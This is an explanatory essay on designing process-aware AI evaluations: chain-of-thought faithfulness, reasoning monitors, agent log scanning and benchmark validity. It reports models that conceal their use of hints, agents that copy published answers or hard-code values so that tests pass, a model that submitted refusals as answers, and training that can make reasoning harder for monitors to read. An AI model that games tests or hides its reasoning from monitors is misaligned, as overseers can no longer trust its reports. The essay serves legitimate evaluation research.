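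Tracing can show what happens inside a model when it follows a hint. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out, and told it that the user had got 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and wrote 0.8 as the cosine as though it had calculated it. Suppressing the features for 4 or 5 made it less likely to write 0.8. When the problem contained the square root of 0.64 instead, the model actually computed the root, and suggesting a different answer did not change its result.

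### When a model needs to write its steps down

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an account can be incomplete without being false. A few sentences can't describe everything in a huge computation. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. This is a fair objection to calling every omission a lie, but an auditor who needs to know about the hint still won't learn of it from an account that omits it.

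A more important reply is that the difficulty of the task matters. A model can use a clue like "the answer is A" directly, without needing to write anything about it. If it can use a clue only by working through several steps, it has to do that work somewhere, most obviously in the chain of thought.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes a test of this idea on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and the open model Qwen3 235B. METR chose mathematics problems that the models always got wrong and whose answers were numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely. It then supplied one of 131 clues, such as an email containing a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta and a note that adding 4 to the solution would give the answer. METR counted a clue as needing written reasoning if the model, answering without any, gave the clue's right solution a probability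 of 1% or less.

In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three where the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is lenient, because a model that wrote out the calculation would meet it even if it claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream. Under a stricter standard that required acknowledging the clue, the models were unreliable even with complicated clues. METR also used a special prompt to get the models to use the clues, which may have made them more open about using them.

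Even so, the written steps were useful for detecting when a model had used a clue. OpenAI's o3 was given each problem and chain of thought, but not the clue, and classified whether the model had used one. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. It did almost as well with simple clues, which the models often did not acknowledge, so a monitor can detect that the written steps don't explain an answer even when they leave out its source.

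Evidence also suggests that models often write steps they do not need. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests 16 leading models to see whether each written step is necessary for the answer. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary on tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive. In o4-mini, a 2025 model trained specifically to reason, the figure was 74 to 88% on five of six tasks. The paper calls unnecessary steps "decorative", but they can still be true, just as somebody who sees at once that a review is positive may give good reasons afterwards.

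Written reasoning will probably become less informative as models need it less. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that models which predict text better also reason better without writing steps. As models improve, more tasks will therefore resemble the simple hints rather than the donkey puzzle, so METR's 2025 result may not hold for the newest models. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had offered some reassurance, but the November study found that some kinds of training can increase models' control over their chains of thought. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also concluded, from the institute's tests of unreleased models, that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

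Developers can also make a model's reasoning less informative by training the model against a monitor that reads that reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, found that an extra stage of training could make degraded reasoning more informative again. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, had already recommended that developers consider such effects, because they thought the opportunity to read a model's reasoning might be fragile.

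### People who misreport their own reasons

People also give false accounts of how they reached a decision. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

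Nisbett and Wilson also cite an experiment from 1931 that closely resembles the hint studies. Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and they usually solved the problem within a minute. Fewer than a third reported the hint. Others said the idea had just come to them.

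Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it. Their evidence was that people who had only heard about an experiment suggested much the same reasons as those who had taken part. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for why its model described carrying. According to both, these self-reports draw on common knowledge of how people usually do such things.

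K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought this evidence justified distrusting only some verbal reports. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), they argued that people can accurately report the thoughts they are attending to while they work. Reports become less reliable when people give them later, explain why they did something, or describe a process so automatic that they never attended to its steps. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 in her head can say the intermediate results aloud as she goes, but she cannot say how she recognised the digit 6.

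The same distinctions fit much of the evidence on models. The model that added 36 and 59 wrote no steps and explained its method afterwards, so the conditions for an accurate report were poor. Conditions were closer to good in METR's tests with complicated clues, because the models wrote down intermediate results while they were still using them. The comparison is limited because Ericsson and Simon's argument rests on a theory of human short-term memory. A person thinking aloud also has a memory separate from the words, whereas a model's written steps are part of the input it uses to produce the next one.

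### Lack of understanding or lack of self-knowledge?

If understanding means giving right answers for relevant reasons, Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of its method shows that it did not know how it added, but not that it failed to understand the sum. The model used the total's size and last digit, which are both relevant to the answer. It also used part of the same method to work out a journal's date, so it was not limited to sums written in one form.

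Benny, by contrast, described his rules accurately and used them consistently, but they were wrong. He would have scored high on a test of reporting his own method, while the model would have failed such a test even though it got the sum right.

An explanation can justify an answer or describe how someone reached it. The difference matters if understanding includes being able to explain, as it did for Naur and Ryle. Carrying the 1 is a good justification of 95, and a teacher who wanted to know why the answer is right should accept it, but it is a bad description of what the model did. The two are easy to confuse because "How did you get that?" can be a request for either.

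A false account does count against understanding if the model cannot use the method it describes. An examiner could test this by asking the model to add two ten-digit numbers by carrying, with every step written out. A model that recited the method but could not follow it would resemble GPT-4o, which explained a rhyme scheme and then broke it. In the cosine problem, the evidence against understanding is instead that the model took its answer from the user. The false account only made this harder to notice.

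The accuracy of the model's account still matters to anyone who uses it to predict what the model will do next. A person who believed that the model carried digits would expect it to handle longer sums by repeating the same easy step in each column. If the model relied only on the two paths that the researchers traced, its estimate would have to be within 5 of the true total, however long the numbers were. For two ten-digit numbers, the error would have to be less than about one part in a billion.

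## How to design an evaluation that looks at process

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer is unreliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described carrying the 1 in an addition problem, but its internal computation showed no sign of this. An evaluator needs evidence that would look different if the system had used another method, and needs to know how often she would misread that evidence.

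### Six steps and an example

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce published research by running the researchers' code. One task told the agent to run three scripts and report the labels of the orange and blue lines in the final graph. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-5.4, a model from early 2026, opened the third script, read the labels in the plotting code and answered correctly without running anything. An evaluator could redesign this test in six steps.

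1. **State the claim that the score must support.** Here it might be "this agent can rerun a study's code and report the result". If the claim were only "this agent can find information in a folder of code", reading the labels would be a fair way to pass.
2. **List the other processes that would also pass.** The agent could read the answer in a file, remember the paper from its training, or guess. Mohl and colleagues found models reporting a p-value as "<0.05" without doing the task, because scientific papers so often contain that figure.
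3. **Choose evidence that separates these processes.** The action log shows whether the scripts ran. An agent could still run them and then report a number it remembered, so the evaluator could also delete some of the study's data beforehand, which would make the published number wrong.
4. **Fix the scoring before seeing any results.** She has to decide whether skipping the scripts cancels the mark or only lowers it.
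5. **Validate the process measure on cases where the process is known.** If a program will search the logs for shortcuts, she can first try it on runs where she left the answer in a file and saw the agent copy it, and on runs where no answer was available.
6. **Keep the measure out of training.** If developers reward a model whenever its log passes the check, it may learn to run the scripts and copy the answer anyway.

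The list in step 2 will never be complete. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that even rigorous evaluators cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will discover. So it is worth reading some successful runs without looking for a particular problem.

### What 445 benchmarks left out

*Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences, found that about half tested abstract qualities such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness" without first establishing a clear, uncontested definition. It also found that 38% reused existing benchmarks or exams, which makes it more likely that models have seen the answers.

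Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. If two models each score about 80% on 500 questions and their errors are independent, a gap of up to five points between them could be due to chance.

*When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and other reviewers, makes eight recommendations for designing evaluations. These include defining the ability being tested, choosing a representative sample of tasks, acknowledging the limits of reused material, preparing for contamination, comparing models statistically, and explaining why the test measures what its designers say it measures.

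Another recommendation is to measure only the ability in question. Many benchmarks require answers in JSON, a strict data format, so a model that formats badly can seem unable to do tasks it understands. A separate formatting test would help distinguish formatting errors from a lack of understanding.

The eighth recommendation, to analyse errors, comes closest to examining process. But error analysis usually starts from wrong answers, so it can miss a shortcut that produces right answers on the test. Evaluators worried about shortcuts should also analyse a sample of the correct answers.

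### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed or related tasks | Whether the method works beyond the original questions | Low once somebody has written the tasks | A failure may have another cause, such as an unfamiliar format |
| Written reasoning | Intermediate steps, plans and sometimes the use of a hint | Low | It may leave out what decided the answer |
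| Action logs | Which files an agent opened and which tools it used | Moderate, and higher for long runs | They do not show what the model remembered or computed internally |
| Internal computation | Parts of the method itself | High, often hours of expert work for one prompt | The picture is partial, and the evaluator needs access to the model |
| Development records | Training data, earlier attempts and the original plan | Low for the developer, but outsiders often cannot get them | The developer can omit or alter them |

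Changed and related tasks are still outcome tests, since the evaluator scores only the answers. Their advantage is that outsiders can often use them without the developer's help.

Written reasoning is easy to check for consistency. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) uses a language model to label whether a chain of thought is consistent with the final answer. The label is deliberately not a claim about the evaluated model's internal process. This check would catch a model that argues for option B and then answers A, but not one that says it carried the 1 to get 95 when it computed the sum another way.

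Development records are often missing even for basic settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt. 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Its framework also covers run logs and preregistered plans, which are dated and serve the same purpose as the plan in a registered report.

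### An orbit model that had not learned Newton's law

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law that also applies to many other problems. It gives the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r as

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a neural network that predicts orbits would also learn this law.

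Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It had 109 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Its predictions for systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet would not move.

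These scores could not show whether the network had learned Newton's law or some other way to continue a curve. The researchers therefore chose a related task, predicting the force on each planet. They trained the network further on the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly.

They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance.

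A poor result could also mean that the task was impossible or that the formula search did not work. To check this, Vafa and colleagues built a simple comparison program that had the true masses, positions and velocities, and estimated each force from the two most similar examples. The search recovered Newton's law from these estimates for all five samples.

The training data included two true forces from each test system, so the network only had to work out how the force changed with distance. This answers another possible objection, that the force depends on the planet's mass, which is almost impossible to infer from the path of a light planet.

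This is good evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law in a form it could apply to a new task. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the finding as showing that forces failed to emerge in the network's internal representations, but the experiment did not show that. Vafa and colleagues deliberately tested what the network did after new training and did not examine its internal representations.

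A similar experiment suggested what such networks learn instead. Networks trained on Othello moves chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. After further training to reconstruct the board, some often put pieces in the wrong places, but the boards they produced still allowed the right set of legal next moves. The networks had apparently kept track of only as much of the board as they needed to predict a move.

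Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of the force test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to work out the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor.

This part of the study is less convincing because the prompt did not label the numbers as forces. For a single planet the masses stay the same, so the force is a constant divided by r². A solver who recognised this relationship could work out every missing value from one of the ten. The models may have learned the law but failed to recognise that it applied. The researchers could have tested this by adding the word "force" to the prompt.

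The method also requires the evaluator to name the theory she is testing for. If the system fails, she can conclude that it has not learned that theory, but she needs further tests to find out what it uses instead.

### Reading agents' logs

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks. They ran agents 21,730 times for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. For four of the benchmarks, they also examined the logs with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to search for behaviour matching a written description.

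In eight runs on AssistantBench, which asks agents to research questions on the web, the agent found the benchmark's answers online. On other benchmarks, agents wrote plausible values directly into programs so that the programs would pass their tests.

From the logs, the researchers also found a mistake in the official code for τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The code included an agent that learned from worked examples, and some of those examples came from the test itself. The researchers had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent and discarded all of them.

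Scores can also understate a model's ability. On CORE-Bench, 40% of failed runs had hit a serious obstacle in the test environment, such as software that would not install, compared with 11% of successful runs. Mohl and colleagues mention a UK AI Security Institute audit of 6,390 logs, which found that one model had refused about 30% of its tasks and submitted the refusals as its answers. A grader that checks only the answer would record those refusals as failures of ability.

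Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. When they removed these tasks, agents' average chance of succeeding five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies a chance of only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. The researchers started with tasks that almost every agent failed, which could make them more likely to discard tasks that were merely hard, so they checked each task by hand.

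#### How often the log readers are wrong

Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of the logs that Docent had flagged for three kinds of behaviour, and found that 87%, 94% and 100% of the flags were correct. They did not measure how many cases Docent had missed, because that would have meant reading long logs it had not flagged.

Mohl and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They instructed language models to act as "scanners" that look for four kinds of fault, including access to the answer. Clear faults were rare in the logs they used for development, so they created more by altering tasks. They tested the finished scanners only on unaltered tasks and compared the results with human judgements.

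For access to the answer, a scanner based on GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the faulty logs and wrongly flagged 16% of the others. One based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% and wrongly flagged 5%. When the researchers counted a flag from either scanner, they caught 75%. If the scanners' misses had been independent, the figure would have been

1 − 0.30 × 0.58 ≈ 83%.

Some faults were therefore hard for both scanners to detect. The true rates may also be lower, because the human reviewers could see the scanners' verdicts and may have agreed with them too readily. The scanners also flagged almost every log from CVE-Bench, even though the agent's job there is to break into web applications and looking for hidden information is part of the task.

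An evaluator also has to decide how many logs to read. Suppose that 5% of runs contain a fault and that a scanner catches half of them. The chance that it finds nothing in 120 runs is

(1 − 0.05 × 0.5)^120 ≈ 5%.

Finding no faults in 120 logs is fairly good evidence that the fault rate is below 5%. A human reader who catches 80% of faults would need about 75 logs for equally strong evidence.

Reading logs is often cheaper than producing them. Kapoor and colleagues' logs contained 2.5 billion tokens, or word fragments. GPT-5 could have read them all once for about $3,100 at its 2025 price of $1.25 per million tokens. But Mohl and colleagues note that some newer evaluations use 100 million to a billion tokens on a single task, which would cost $125 to $1,250 to read at the same price.

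Some searches do not need a language model. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes a scanner that finds missing software by searching for a standard error message. For very long runs, *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that turns the log into a timeline whose entries link to the original text, so a person can check the few steps that matter without reading the whole log.

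### How much a clean audit adds

In the first example of Bayes' rule, a pass left the examiner 61% confident that the system understood its subject. Suppose that she then audits how the system worked. The audit flags 80% of systems that use a shortcut and wrongly flags 10% of those that understand. If it flags nothing, her confidence rises to

0.61 × 0.90 / (0.61 × 0.90 + 0.39 × 0.20) ≈ 88%.

The gain shrinks as the audit catches fewer shortcuts. The table includes the two scanners' error rates, although the scanners looked for only one kind of shortcut.

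| Audit | Shortcuts flagged | Sound work flagged | Confidence if nothing flagged | Confidence if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 10% | 88% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 scanner | 70% | 16% | 82% | 27% |
| Moderate | 50% | 10% | 74% | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.6 scanner | 42% | 5% | 72% | 16% |
| Weak | 20% | 10% | 64% | 44% |
| Useless | 10% | 10% | 61% | 61% |

The Sonnet scanner rarely raises a false alarm, so its flags are strong evidence of a shortcut. It also misses more than half the faults, so the absence of a flag is weaker evidence that there are none than it is with the GPT-5.4 scanner.

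A second strong audit that found nothing would raise the examiner's confidence from 88% to 97%, but only if its errors were independent of the first audit's.

Bayes' rule treats process and outcome evidence the same way. Her confidence would also rise from 61% to 88% if the system passed a second outcome test that 90% of systems with understanding pass and 20% of systems with a shortcut pass. She should choose whichever kind of evidence separates the two groups better for the money.

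### Gating or weighting

An evaluator who finds a violation can cancel the success (gating) or subtract something from the score (weighting). A company would much prefer an agent that declines to answer to one that leaks the user's credit card details while failing the task, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give both agents zero.

Gating does not solve this problem. Suppose agent A completes 90 of 100 tasks but leaks a card number in five of them, while agent B completes 80 and never leaks one.

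| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Count successes | 90 | 80 |
| Weighting: subtract half a point for each leak | 87.5 | 80 |
| Gating: a leak cancels the success | 85 | 80 |
| Weighting: subtract five points for each leak | 65 | 80 |

Under gating, a leaked card counts as no worse than an unfinished task, so agent A still wins. Gating works well when a violation makes the result worthless but does no further harm. A small deduction makes more sense for qualities that vary by degree, such as how readable a program is. If a violation is much worse than failing the task, the evaluator needs a large deduction or a separate limit on how often violations may happen.

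Gating also magnifies an auditor's mistakes, because a single false flag gives a sound run a score of zero. Whichever rule they choose, evaluators should publish successes and violations separately, so that a bank and a games company can apply different penalties to the same results.

### Checking the process measure

A measure can have "process" in its name and still measure something else. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (Doleh, Somers and Chinnam, 2026) presents a questionnaire for scoring how AI models think. A language model, DeepSeek-Chat V3, scores each response from 1 to 5 on 54 questions, six for each of nine qualities such as "memory integration" and "cognitive load".

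The questionnaire went through seven rounds of revision, and each version was tested on new responses. This process showed that an early version penalized responses for not using tools even when no tools were available.

Their main evidence is that the six marks for each quality tend to rise and fall together. They measure this with Cronbach's alpha. For k questions with an average correlation of r, its standardised form is

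α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

In the final version, alpha ranged from 0.77 to 0.92, above the target of 0.70. But with six questions, an average correlation of only 0.4 between them gives an alpha of 0.80, and a judge's general impression could produce that much correlation. A teacher who likes a pupil's neat handwriting may also give the essay high marks for planning, care and insight.

The results for all nine qualities also missed the target on one measure of statistical fit. Doleh and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of that measure with small statistical models.

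The more serious problem is that the assessor sees only the finished response, and some items on the questionnaire, such as factual accuracy, concern the outcome. Doleh and colleagues did not test the scores on responses whose process they knew. They could have had a model answer the same questions with and without an answer key, and checked whether the scores differed. They consider the questionnaire ready for basic use with some caveats. On this evidence, it gives fairly consistent ratings of how a response reads, but nobody has shown that those ratings indicate how the model produced it.

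### Keeping the measure out of training

An audit that works today may stop working if developers train a model to pass it. If such training reduced the share of shortcuts the audit flags from 80% to 20%, a clean result would raise the examiner's confidence by three percentage points instead of 27.

This can happen even if nobody uses the audit as a reward in training. Suppose that a developer makes ten versions of a model that uses a shortcut, and that each has an independent 20% chance of escaping the audit. The chance that at least one escapes is

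1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

A developer who releases the version with the cleanest audit may unknowingly release one that relies on a shortcut the audit missed. The evaluator should ask how many versions the developer audited and reserve some checks for the final version.

Developers still need to know the rules. An airline can tell them that an agent must get a customer's consent before charging a card, and they can train the agent to do so. But the airline should keep private the exact method it uses to look for violations. It should also retest that method on known violations whenever a new model arrives, because the new model's violations may leave different traces.

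### The case for outcome tests

Outcome tests avoid much of this trouble. A program can compare thousands of answers with a key, and two laboratories that use the same key will give the same answers the same score. A correct answer also earns credit if it was reached by a method the evaluator never thought of.

Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that evaluators should not dictate how an agent succeeds, because "a win is a win". They reply that a benchmark has to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere. This is a good reply when the shortcut depends on the test. For example, an agent can copy a benchmark's published answers, but a customer's task will not come with answers to copy. The reply is weaker when the shortcut would also help the customer. Someone who only wants the labels on a graph is better off with an agent that reads them in the code than with one that spends hours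 running scripts.

Outcome tests can also rank systems correctly when the scores are misleading. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test pictures for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. Sanmi Koyejo recounts in *Compass and certificate* that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the classifiers stayed in almost the same order. The old scores would have worked well for choosing the best classifier, but they could have badly misled someone who needed a particular level of accuracy.

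Koyejo compares the first use of a benchmark to a compass and the second to a certificate. Researchers mostly need a compass. In 2012 a neural network beat other programs on ImageNet by a wide margin and helped start the deep learning boom. Researchers could see from the result that the approach was worth pursuing before anyone understood how the network recognised a dog. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they led to progress anyway.

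But rankings are not always stable. Koyejo calls the ImageNet result a "proof of possibility" and notes that a ranking can change if some developers prepare their models for a test more than others do. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the leading agent dropped to fifth place.

An outcome test is enough when the claim is only about results, the evaluator can sample new cases from those the system will face, nobody has tuned the system to the test, and mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. For example, a newspaper choosing software to transcribe interviews can run 20 new recordings through each program and count the wrong words, and its reporters can replay a recording if a quotation looks odd.

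A hospital that wants to use the same software to record drug doses needs more evidence, because one wrong number could kill a patient and the nurse who reads it may have no reason to doubt it. Koyejo notes that a company can try a product on itself before relying on it, whereas a regulator often has to decide before anyone uses it. A regulator approving the hospital's software would want to know whether it leaves a gap or guesses when a word is unclear, which a count of wrong words would not show.
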